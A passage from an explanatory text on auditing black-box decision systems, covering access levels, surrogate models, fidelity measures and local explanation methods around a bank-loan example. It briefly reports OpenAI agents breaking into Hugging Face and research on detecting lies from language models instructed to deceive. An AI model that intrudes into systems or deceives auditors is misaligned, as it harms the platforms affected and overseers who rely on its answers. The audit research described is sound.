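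Companies also have a reason to resist active auditing, since answers that determine the gap may let an auditor copy the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) tries to limit this by having the auditor submit one applicant from each group together. With two groups, the bank answers 1 if it would lend only to the first applicant, −1 if it would lend only to the second, and 0 if it would treat them alike. The average answer equals the gap in approval rates, however the auditor pairs the applicants.

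A bias probe is a rule that predicts these comparisons. The auditor starts with a list of candidate probes and draws random pairs of applicants. If all the remaining probes predict the same answer for a pair, the auditor skips it. Otherwise, the auditor sends the pair to the system and discards the probes that were wrong. The auditor can then use any surviving probe to estimate the gap and find where it is widest, for instance at which combinations of income. The probe does not show that income causes the gap.

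On three datasets, including German credit records, the method's error after 1,000 queries was generally well below that of random sampling and of reconstructing the model, although reconstruction sometimes recovered the model exactly. On the data about defendants, the method and Yan and Zhang's method had errors of 0.00002 and 0.00005, a difference that does not matter in practice. Each query involves at least two applicants, so query counts are not directly comparable with counts of single applications.

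The bank is only partly protected. An answer of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions, and only a 0 leaves the auditor unsure whether the bank approved both people or refused both. That ambiguity does not harm an estimate of the gap, but it could be a serious problem for an applicant who wants to know about her own case.

### Whether queries are enough

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have black-box access at a minimum. Evidence from queries is clearly about the system itself, and the company need not reveal its code or data. The same test also works on different kinds of model, even before a company deploys them. They accept that queries cannot show what developers intended or whether those developers followed good practice, and that auditors will often need some further information.

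Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that rigorous audits need more than this minimum. They distinguish white-box access, which lets auditors see the model's weights and internal calculations, from grey-box access, which lets them see only some of these. Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data and records of how the company built and uses the system. They argue that no finite number of queries can rule out every failure, that auditors may not think of the inputs that would expose a fault, and that a company that knows the tests can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the flaw.

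Many of their examples concern language and vision models with vast numbers of possible inputs. A model with three features is far easier to cover with queries, but two of their points still apply fully: the bank can prepare for a known test, and an auditor would need outside-the-box access to find out whether a person took part in decisions like Uber's.

Companies object that deeper access could leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses on the company's servers without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Auditors would also have to keep what they learn confidential, as financial auditors do.

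A company can give auditors access and still control the audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite the investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

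Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access to a model. One of them also wrote the defence of black-box access with Alur. For each of three audit tasks, the team trained neural networks to act as the auditor and varied the access to the model, the number of queries and the computing power, which they represented by the size of the auditing network. They ran each combination 64 times.

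| Task | Models audited | Access, from least to most | Queries | Parameters in the auditing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a manipulated answer | 1,500 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
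| Detect a lie | 4 language models | Reply text, word probabilities, six hidden layers | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Access to a model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between its input and output, cut the average error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger auditing networks cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network had at least 10,000 parameters. Deeper access helped little because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

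Detecting manipulation gave the opposite result. Here a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a similar input that had received the opposite decision with about the same confidence. An auditor who saw only predictions did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50 regardless of queries or computing power. Access to raw scores raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. Full access therefore made manipulation easier to detect, but not reliably, since the average AUC was still only about 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Queries beyond about 100 per model added little.

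For lies told by language models, most of the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which raised the AUC by 0.13 on average. An auditor with that layer and 100 transcripts reached an AUC of 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With the layer and 3,000 transcripts, the AUC was 0.98. But the networks were trained on data from models instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the AUC with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra access or data sometimes lowered it.

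Goyal and colleagues knew the true gap of every classifier and which answers were false, which no real auditor would know, and they trained the auditing networks on that knowledge. Their classifiers were small and learned from artificial data, and their auditors could not choose each query based on earlier answers. Better methods might also achieve more with the same resources, so the exact figures will not carry over to a bank. The contrast between the tasks is more likely to carry over, because it follows from where the relevant information lies.

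The negotiation should therefore depend on what the auditor needs to find out. If the auditor wants to measure the approval gap, a bank that refuses to open its model can reasonably offer more queries and better records instead. If the auditor doubts that the answers come from the model that decides real loans, more "grant" or "refuse" answers from the same source are a poor substitute for access. The auditor then needs scores, internal calculations or independent records of real decisions. The section on checking the company's honesty explains how to use them.

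## Building a surrogate model and measuring its fidelity

A matched pair tests a suspicion the auditor already has. To find faults nobody has thought of, the auditor can use some of the agreed queries to build a surrogate, a simple and readable model fitted to imitate the audited model's answers. This section covers surrogates that imitate the whole model, and the next covers those fitted around one decision.

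### From answers to candidate faults

The work has six steps:

1. Choose a set of applications, real or invented.
2. Send them to the bank's model and record the answers.
3. Fit a readable model to those answers, ignoring whether anyone repaid.
4. Compare the surrogate with the bank's model on fresh applications that played no part in the fitting.
5. Look through the surrogate for anything that would breach the standard, such as a weight on the postcode or a risk that rises with income.
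6. Test each candidate fault on the bank's own model, for example with matched pairs.

An auditor who skips the last step may accuse the bank of a fault that exists only in the surrogate.

Real applications show how the model treats the people who apply, but their features are often correlated. If people in P = 1 postcodes also earn less, the surrogate may attribute part of the postcode's effect to income. The auditor can avoid this by inventing applications in which income and postcode vary independently. Some of these invented applications will describe people who are unlikely to exist, and a complicated model may treat them in ways that no real applicant would experience.

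The surrogate's form affects what the auditor can see in it. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, with an answer at each end point, or leaf. A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a case determines the result. An additive model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and the auditor can plot each contribution as a curve. An analyst usually writes the surrogate, but in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model's versions matched most of the audited models more closely than an analyst's did.

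For the bank's formula, an additive surrogate needs only a constant and three weights. A tree needs a separate income threshold for every combination of defaults and postcode, which means six thresholds and 12 leaves for applicants with up to two defaults. A reader has to compare branches to notice that the postcode raises the threshold by the same €1,167 every time. But if the bank counted defaults only against people in P = 1 postcodes, a small tree would show the rule clearly, while an additive model with one curve per feature could not represent it.

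Auditors usually have to trade readability against fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate matches what the audited model does. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, writes the trade-off as a single quantity to minimise:

L(g, h) + λR(g)

Here h is the audited model, g is the surrogate, L measures how much their outputs differ, R measures the surrogate's complexity, and λ is the weight the auditor gives to complexity. No setting of λ is guaranteed to give a good result. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues observed in *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems* (2019) that rule-based surrogates for whole models are often either too crude to be accurate or too complex to read. They proposed explaining many single decisions first and then merging similar explanations into general rules. If only a complex surrogate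 fits, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends publishing readable summaries with it and marking the regions where a surrogate for the whole model is unreliable.

### Measuring fidelity for scores and decisions

If the bank returns scores, the usual measure is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(z(x) − g(x))² / Σ(z(x) − z̄)²

The sums run over the fresh applications, z(x) is the bank's score, g(x) is the surrogate's, and z̄ is the bank's average score. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means the surrogate does no better than giving everyone the average score, and a negative value means it does worse.

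If the bank returns only decisions, the auditor can measure fidelity as the share of applications on which the surrogate and the bank's model agree, as Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) do in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*. Agreement is misleading when one decision is rare. The French welfare agency flags fewer than one household in a hundred, so a surrogate that flagged nobody would agree with the agency's model more than 99 per cent of the time. The auditor should therefore also report agreement separately for the cases the audited model flagged and for those it did not.

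Neither measure tests whether the audited model's predictions are accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the real costs. A linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78. To check whether a bank's scores reflect real risk, an auditor also needs data on whether borrowers repaid.

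### A surrogate that omits the postcode

High fidelity also fails to show that a model ignores a forbidden feature. Suppose that defaults, income and postcode are independent among the bank's applicants, that D has a variance of 0.5 and I a variance of 1, and that 20 per cent of applicants have P = 1. The variance of P is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With independent features, the variance of the bank's score is the sum of what each feature contributes:

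0.9² × 0.5 + 0.6² × 1 + 0.7² × 0.16 = 0.405 + 0.360 + 0.078 = 0.843

A surrogate without the postcode can reproduce the contributions of defaults and income, which come to 0.765. Its R² is 0.765/0.843, or about 0.91. The best surrogate of this kind is

g = −0.36 + 0.9D − 0.6(I − 2)

The constant is −0.36 instead of −0.5 because the fitting spreads the average effect of the postcode, 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, over all applicants.

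For the refused applicant, g is −0.36 + 0.9 − 0.48 = 0.06, so the surrogate refuses her too. An auditor who checked only her case would find that the decisions match and would blame her default for the refusal. But the bank lends to her colleague across the postcode line, who has the same default. The surrogate also gives the colleague 0.06, so it refuses someone the bank accepts.

The auditor could end up with this surrogate without making an obvious mistake. The bank's records might not contain postcodes. Or the auditor might measure disagreement as 1 − R² and add a penalty of 0.1 per feature to keep the surrogate simple. The full three-feature formula then has a total of 0.3, while the version without the postcode has a lower total of 0.093 + 0.2 = 0.293, so the fitting drops the postcode.

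Leaving a forbidden feature out of the surrogate lowers R² less when the feature affects a smaller group. If only 2 per cent of applicants lived in P = 1 postcodes, the surrogate's R² would be about 0.99, although each of those applicants would face the same penalty as before. Correlation with other features can hide the effect further. For example, if people in these postcodes earned less, the surrogate would absorb part of the postcode's effect by giving income more weight.

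### Fidelity within each group

An auditor who knows each applicant's postcode can expose the problem by measuring fidelity separately for each group. The surrogate scores everyone in a P = 1 postcode 0.56 too low and everyone else 0.14 too high. The difference between these errors, 0.7, equals the weight that the surrogate left out. The surrogate's R² is 0.97 among applicants with P = 0 but only 0.59 among those with P = 1.

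Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved a general version of this link. Write the surrogate's output for each person as the audited model's output plus an error. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

gap in surrogate − gap in model = average error in group A − average error in group B

where each gap is group A's average output minus group B's. In the running example, the bank's model has a gap of 0.7 in average score between the postcodes and the surrogate has none. An auditor who judged the bank by the surrogate would find no disparity. The theorem concerns average errors, in which mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, so a surrogate can reproduce the gap between groups and still be wrong about many individuals.

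Balagopalan and colleagues also measured how often a surrogate's fidelity differs between groups. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four datasets and fitted trees and additive models to imitate them. For a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, the additive surrogate's agreement in the worst-served racial group was 13.5 percentage points below its overall agreement, and the tree's was 11.5 points below. On the other three datasets, which covered income, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, the shortfall was never more than 1.5 points. Fitting the trees to equal numbers from each group did not reliably reduce the shortfall.

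They found that the group with the worst surrogate was not always the minority. The 200 applications used earlier to compare refusal rates show how this can happen. All the applicants have one default, and for them the surrogate without the postcode uses a single income threshold of €2,900. Its decisions match the bank's for all 100 minority applicants. But it refuses the 70 majority applicants who earn €2,800, whom the bank accepts, so agreement is 30 per cent for the majority and 65 per cent overall. The surrogate's scores for these 70 people are only 0.14 too high, but that is enough for it to refuse them.

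Fidelity can also vary with features that don't define a protected group. Eshbaugh fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicted Californian house prices, fitting the surrogate only on homes in the middle 80 per cent by local income. The surrogate's R² was about 0.65 for those homes and for the richest tenth, but 0.289 for the poorest tenth. If the surrogate is a decision tree, the auditor can check fidelity at each leaf. *ReasonX* (2026) defines this as the estimated probability that the audited model gives the same answer as the leaf. The auditor should distrust any rule that ends at a leaf where this probability is low.

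As with approval rates, the margin of error for the surrogate's agreement with the bank is wider in small groups. If the two agree 95 per cent of the time, the margin is about 3 percentage points for 200 random applications but nearly 7 for a group with only 40 of those applications.

### Distill-and-Compare

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018; first posted in 2017) describes a method that needs no queries and on which much later work builds. The auditor needs only a set of past cases with the hidden model's scores, the real outcomes and some of the features. The auditor fits two models to these cases. The mimic model, which is the surrogate, predicts the scores. The outcome model predicts what happened, such as whether the borrower defaulted. Both are additive models of the same kind, so the auditor can subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's. If the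 mimic's curve for age lies above the outcome model's at some age, the hidden model assigns more risk to people of that age than their outcomes suggest.

The subtraction makes sense only if both models use comparable scales. Where the relationship between scores and outcomes was not linear, Tan and colleagues first transformed the scores to make it linear. They also refitted both models on many splits of the data to get confidence intervals, which they used to distinguish real differences from noise.

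They applied the method to four scores. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error of the additive mimic.

| Score | What it predicts | What was known about it | Typical error of the mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-Frisk | Whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon | The whole formula | 0.00 on a scale of 0 to 5 |
| Chicago Police | Involvement in a shooting, as offender or victim | Which 8 of 16 features it used | 17.2 on a scale of 0 to 500 |
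| Lending Club | Default on a loan | Neither its inputs nor its type | 2.60 on a scale of 2 to 36 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Neither its inputs nor its type | 2.01 on a scale of 1 to 10 |

The Stop-and-Frisk and Chicago scores tested the method. The New York formula gives 3 points for one circumstance of a stop and 1 point for each of two others. The mimic recovered those weights and gave zero to every other feature. In Chicago, it assigned no importance to the eight features that the police said they did not use, including race and sex. Those features were informative in the outcome model, so the mimic's result was not merely due to their being useless for prediction.

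COMPAS is a proprietary score that has long been scrutinised for racial bias. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained scores and outcomes for fewer than 7,000 people through a public records request to a Florida county. The mimic and the outcome model showed similar effects for previous offences but different effects for race. COMPAS rated African Americans as riskier, and white people as less risky, than the outcomes supported. It also rated women as riskier than their outcomes supported, and rated 18- and 19-year-olds as low risk, although the outcome model showed the highest risk at about that age. Only 3 per cent of the sample were aged 18 to 20, so the auditors had little data on the youngest people. Tan and colleagues note that the recorded outcomes may also reflect past discrimination against African Americans.

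The Lending Club result is closest to the running example. Among loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, having a mortgage raised the actual risk of default more than in later years. The company's score reflected this change only weakly, perhaps because it updated its model cautiously. Outcomes are known only for loans that Lending Club financed, and a bank's auditor would face the same limit.

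#### Testing for missing features

Tan and colleagues also devised a test for whether the auditor's data lack an important feature. If the hidden model uses a missing feature that helps to predict real outcomes, the mimic and the outcome model should both make larger errors on the same people. The auditor checks whether the sizes of the two models' errors are correlated. For COMPAS, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores, the correlation was zero or very close to zero.

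Other evidence supported the same conclusion for COMPAS. Linear models, additive models and random forests, which combine many trees, all missed its scores by about 2 points out of 10. Adding 3,000 people to the mimic's data reduced the typical error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of cases was probably not the main cause of the error.

The test detects a missing feature only if that feature predicts the real outcome, so it can miss the kind that matters most in a discrimination audit. If the bank penalised a postcode that had no bearing on repayment, the missing postcode would cause errors in the mimic but not in the outcome model, and the two models' errors need not be correlated.

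#### Why the mimic should include protected features

Tan and colleagues deliberately included race and sex as inputs to the mimic, even where the hidden model might not use them, because leaving them out would spread any bias across correlated features, where it is harder to see. However, a weight on race in the mimic does not prove that the hidden model has race as an input. If someone auditing the bank's model had data on ethnicity but not postcode, the surrogate would put a positive weight on ethnicity, even though the bank's formula does not contain it. The weight would reflect a real disparity but point to the wrong source. The same caution applies to the COMPAS finding on race, because features do seem to be missing from those data.

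### Matching answers for different reasons

A surrogate that predicts a system's answers well may still mislead an auditor about the reasons for them. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether openly available language models can stand in for closed ones. They gave 11 models yes-or-no questions about short texts and measured how well each model's confidence predicted another's. They then removed one sentence at a time and compared how much each removal changed the models' answers. The median squared correlation between pairs of models was 0.718 for confidence and 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences, so models that agreed on an answer often relied on different parts of the text.

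Part of the agreement on answers came from both models making the easy distinction between yes and no. For one pair, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions, but when the questions were split by correct answer, it was 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other. When both models answered correctly, they could agree more closely on the effects of removals than on confidence, the reverse of the usual pattern.

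A bank's auditor can use this test by making the same change to the inputs of the surrogate and the bank's model, then comparing how their scores change. Changing an applicant's postcode moves the bank's score by 0.7 but doesn't move the score of a surrogate that leaves out postcode. A single matched pair therefore reveals an omission that was not apparent from an R² of 0.91, though the auditor has to think of changing the postcode.

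*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated a real audit and found the same difficulty. The news outlet The Markup had collected Amazon listings and trained a model to imitate the company's product rankings. Rawal and colleagues trained several such models, with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.72, and used standard methods to find the features that mattered most in each. In The Markup's version, these were the product's reviews and whether Amazon owned the brand. A random forest with different settings and the same accuracy, 0.69, gave a different ranking of features. Amazon could therefore dispute the findings by pointing to a different model. All these models got around three in ten predictions wrong, so they could differ considerably from one another.

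Rawal and colleagues propose fitting one additive model directly to the recorded outputs, randomly hiding features during fitting so that the model learns to estimate the output from any subset of them. The size of a feature's contribution then shows how much knowing its value should change a prediction of the system's output. On the Amazon data, this method also identified products sold by Amazon itself as important, which the earlier analysis had missed. It suits regulators who can see a system's past outputs but cannot send it new inputs.

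Rawal and colleagues say that the method needs no imitation of Amazon's system, but an additive model fitted to a system's outputs is still a surrogate in the sense used here. Fixing the model's form in advance removes the dispute over which surrogate to explain. The model measures how well features predict the system's answers, whether or not they cause them, so on the bank's records it could assign importance to ethnicity when the formula uses postcode. An auditor with query access should still change each suspected feature and check whether the bank's decision changes.

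The surrogate's reasons matter less for some tasks, such as choosing audit queries. Hartmann and colleagues tried three different small language models as surrogates for this task and got similar errors with each. The surrogates only have to imitate the audited model's answers well enough to find informative queries.

### Exact copies

A surrogate has perfect fidelity if it gives the same answer as the bank's model for every possible application. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a method that turns a collection of decision trees into the smallest single tree with identical answers. The method requires access to the original trees. Even checking whether one tree matches a collection is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Rudin objects that approximate surrogates add errors of their own, as part of a wider argument for replacing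 black boxes altogether. The section on correcting decisions discusses that argument.

Khouna and colleagues showed that queries alone can produce an exact copy of a tree-based model if the company also returns counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received the other decision, and here it must be the nearest one. Their method works as follows:

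1. Take the whole range of possible inputs as one box and query the point at its centre.
2. Ask for the nearest input inside the box that gets a different answer.
3. If there is one, cut the box at each value that had to change, and repeat from the centre of each new box.
4. If there is none, every input in the box gets the same answer, so that part of the copy is finished.

In tests on decision trees, the method needed far fewer queries than the only earlier method that guarantees an exact copy. The auditor can also stop early and keep an approximate copy. But the number of queries can grow quickly with the number of features. If a model cuts each feature at ten values, the worst case is on the order of 1,000 queries for three features and a million for six.

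The guarantee also depends on the bank returning the nearest counterfactual every time, restricting the search to whatever box the auditor specifies, and reporting truthfully when the box contains none. An ordinary refusal letter that mentions one possible change provides much less information.

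## Explaining a single decision

A surrogate for the whole model can match the bank's decisions on most applications and still misidentify the reason for one refusal. To explain a single decision, an auditor can instead use a method that starts from that application. LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations are four common ones. All four need only black-box access, but some need many queries. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) evaluated a model with 12 features 5,000 times for each LIME explanation and 60,000 times for each SHAP explanation. An auditor limited to a few thousand queries would have to ask the bank to compute explanations like these.

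### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a linear surrogate around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Make many altered copies of the application.
2. Send them to the model and record its outputs.
3. Give each copy x′ a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original x: π(x′) = exp(−distance(x, x′)²/σ²). The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
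4. Choose a limited number of features and find the linear model g that minimises Σ π(x′)[f(x′) − g(x′)]², where f is the audited model's output.
5. Report the coefficients of g as the explanation.

In the original version, g works on a simplified yes-or-no description of the input. The example here uses the features themselves.

If the bank returns log-odds, LIME recovers the three weights in its formula exactly, whatever the width, because the formula is already linear.

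If the bank returns only "grant" or "refuse", the coefficients depend on how far the copies spread. Suppose the auditor gives each copy zero or one default and either kind of postcode, in equal proportions, and counts all copies equally. Coding a refusal as 1 and a loan as 0 gives these results for two ranges of income around the applicant's €2,800:

| Incomes in the copies | One default | Postcode with P = 1 | Each extra €1,000 |
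|---|---|---|---|
| €2,700 to €2,900 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| €800 to €4,800 | 0.38 | 0.29 | −0.28 |

Income never changes the decision in the narrow range, so an explanation would leave it out, but in the wide range income matters almost as much as the postcode.

The narrow fit has another weakness. Within that range, the bank refuses only people who have both a default and a P = 1 postcode. A linear model cannot represent this joint condition, so it splits the effect equally between the two factors. If the auditor counts any output above 0.5 as a refusal, the fit gets every copy right, yet its coefficients don't show that neither factor is enough alone. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested reporting how well the fit matches the model on the copies, but here a check that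 compares only decisions would find no errors.

### SHAP

SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and an average score among her features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the method of division from Shapley values, which game theorists use to share a payoff among players who earned it together. The contribution of feature j is

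φ(j) = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here m is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain j. The value v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in some reference population. The formula is equivalent to starting from the average score, revealing the applicant's features one at a time, and recording how much each one changes the average, then averaging each feature's changes over every possible order.

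The order makes no difference for the bank's formula, because the formula adds up its terms. Each feature contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the average applicant earns €2,600 and has 0.5 defaults, and 20 per cent of applicants have P = 1.

| | Applicant | Average | Calculation | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | | | −0.5 + 0.45 − 0.36 + 0.14 | −0.27 |
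| Income (thousands) | 2.8 | 2.6 | −0.6 × 0.2 | −0.12 |
| Defaults | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 | +0.45 |
| Postcode | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 × 0.8 | +0.56 |
| Applicant's score | | | | 0.62 |

The postcode contributes most, even though a default has a larger weight in the formula. The average is 0.5 for defaults and 0.2 for P, so the applicant's postcode (P = 1) is further from the average than her one default is.

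The order in which features are revealed matters when they interact. Suppose the bank adds 0.9 only for people with both a default and a P = 1 postcode, and we compare the applicant with someone who has neither. Revealing the default first adds nothing, and the postcode then adds 0.9. In the opposite order, the default adds the 0.9. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each feature 0.45.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive explanation satisfies three conditions. The contributions must sum to the model's output, a missing feature must contribute nothing, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to the output in every combination with other features. But the proof takes as given the function v, which assigns an output to each subset of known features. To define v, someone has to choose the reference population and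 decide how to fill in the features not yet revealed.

Lundberg and Lee defined v by averaging the model's output over people who resemble the applicant in the features already revealed. This could give ethnicity a nonzero contribution even though the bank's formula does not use it, because knowing someone's ethnicity changes the expected postcode. A common alternative, interventional SHAP, fills in the remaining features without regard to the revealed ones. It gives zero to any feature the model ignores, so it is better for finding out what the model uses. However, it may query the model on combinations of features that hardly any real applicant has.

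### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that is enough, nearly always, to produce the decision the applicant received. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced the method partly because a LIME explanation gives no indication of which other cases it applies to. An anchor applies to every case that meets its conditions. Two quantities describe a rule A:

precision(A) = share of the inputs satisfying A that get the same decision as x

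coverage(A) = share of all inputs that satisfy A

Both shares depend on the population the auditor draws inputs from. The search starts with an empty rule, which covers everyone. At each step, it tries adding each available condition, uses queries to test the most promising candidates, and keeps the one with the highest estimated precision. It stops when the precision has reached a chosen level, such as 95 per cent, with sufficient statistical confidence. Among rules that reach this level, the method gives priority to those with wider coverage.

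To find an anchor for the refused applicant, consider only people with one default. Suppose their incomes follow a normal distribution with a mean of €2,600 and a standard deviation of €1,000, whatever their postcode. Two possible rules are:

| Rule for refusal, among people with one default | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €2,800 or less | 93% | 58% |
| Postcode with P = 1 and income below €3,833 | 100% | 18% |

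The only exceptions to the income rule are people with P = 0 who earn between €2,667 and €2,800, including the applicant's colleague across the postcode line. If the auditor requires a precision of 90 per cent, the income rule qualifies and has much wider coverage, so the explanation omits the postcode. At 95 per cent, any rule that covers the applicant must include the postcode to qualify.

Anchors can also point an auditor towards a forbidden feature. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model that predicted whether people released from prison would be rearrested. One anchor for "rearrested" was being male, black and unmarried, with one to five previous offences and a crime that was not against property. They concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair. The anchor shows that the model nearly always predicts rearrest when all these conditions hold, but not that changing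 race alone would alter the prediction. An auditor can test that with a matched pair of inputs that differ only in race.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation could offer the refused applicant any of the three single changes given earlier: removing the default, moving to a P = 0 postcode, or earning about €1,034 more a month.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search into a minimisation problem:

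minimise λ[f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d is the distance between the original and changed applications. The first term moves the model's output toward y′, while the second keeps the change small. The search increases λ until the model's output for x′ is close enough to y′.

The smallest change depends on how the auditor measures distance. With income in thousands of euros and no further scaling, the default and postcode changes each have a distance of 1, and the income change has a distance of 1.034. If the auditor instead divides each change by the feature's standard deviation (1 for income, 0.71 for defaults and 0.4 for postcode), the income change becomes the smallest at 1.03, followed by the default at 1.41 and the postcode at 2.5.

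Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the median value. The postcode's median absolute deviation is zero because 80 per cent of applicants have P = 0, so the formula would divide by zero. The auditor has to choose another scale for the postcode, and that scale determines how readily the postcode appears in the explanations.

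Their tests used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They asked what would have to change about each student for the network to predict an average grade. The first results included impossible values for race, such as 0.3 and −0.4, so they forced race to be 0 or 1. When they measured the size of the changes without scaling, one student's counterfactual had an earlier grade average of 8.4, far outside the usual range. Dividing by standard deviations gave 2.9 instead. The counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network treated them worse because of their race.

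The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although the same network had scored those students. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a protected attribute unchanged does not show that the attribute was irrelevant. Similarly, if the bank tells the applicant only that €1,034 more would have been enough, she does not learn whether the postcode mattered.

### Why explanations of one decision disagree

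For the bank's scores, LIME gives the applicant's default the largest coefficient, SHAP gives her postcode the largest contribution, and a counterfactual scaled by standard deviations changes only her income. All three explanations are correct. LIME measures how much the score moves when a feature changes by one unit, SHAP compares her with an average applicant, and the counterfactual gives the smallest change that would alter the decision.

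*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) traces differences between explanations of one decision to four sources: the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary (the line between inputs that get one decision and inputs that get the other), and the reference data. The choices behind an explanation matter most in what the paper calls adversarial contexts, where the company and the person asking have opposing interests. A bank could select whichever explanation suits it, a problem covered in the later section on honesty, but an auditor choosing in good faith faces the same ambiguity.

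#### Different methods

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on credit risk. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but ordered them differently, and LIME's top feature, outright home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The paper advises against averaging two such rankings because the result reflects how the analyst scaled the numbers. Using only the features that both methods select, or every feature that either selects, is easier to defend.

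*XALIGN* (2026) found a smaller conflict in another credit example. LIME and a version of SHAP for decision trees agreed on the direction of age's effect, but a different way of estimating SHAP values did not fully confirm it. All the methods agreed on the direction of the effects of loan length and size. The paper recommends presenting a feature as uncertain when methods disagree about it. Agreement is a useful reason to test a feature first, but a feature the methods disagree about can still affect the decision. In the running example, the postcode has a real effect even though the three methods rank it differently.

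A single counterfactual method can produce many different explanations for the same decision. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in German credit records with 20 features.

#### Settings and random variation

LIME's width is one such setting, and the way it alters inputs is another. Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, explained a model that predicted whether bank clients would take out a term deposit. Ordinary LIME could create impossible clients, such as someone with a date of last contact whom the bank had never contacted. When the researchers ruled out such combinations, two of the five most important features changed. They also proposed measuring an explanation's fidelity over all permitted inputs near the original, and calculated how many random samples give a reliable estimate. This makes explanations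 easier to compare, but the user still has to decide which inputs to permit.

Explanations from LIME and the usual sampling version of SHAP also vary randomly between runs. Patel measured this variation while testing a routine change to the data, replacing each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. The model, a random forest that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, stayed fixed. Patel used six sets of bands and explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time.

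SHAP's figure for age changed by more than its random variation with all six sets of bands. LIME's did so with only two, but LIME was not more reliable, because its results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between identical runs, which made a real change harder to detect. Depending on the bands, SHAP's figure for age changed greatly for 45 to 94 per cent of people while their predicted class stayed the same. The order of the features hardly changed, so a report that named only the top three would have looked stable. An auditor should therefore repeat an explanation with different random seeds before treating a difference in its numbers as a finding.

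SHAP's explanations changed partly because banding the ages gave the model different inputs. Patel proved that banding is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with a rounded age, compared with reference people whose ages are also rounded.

#### The shape of the boundary

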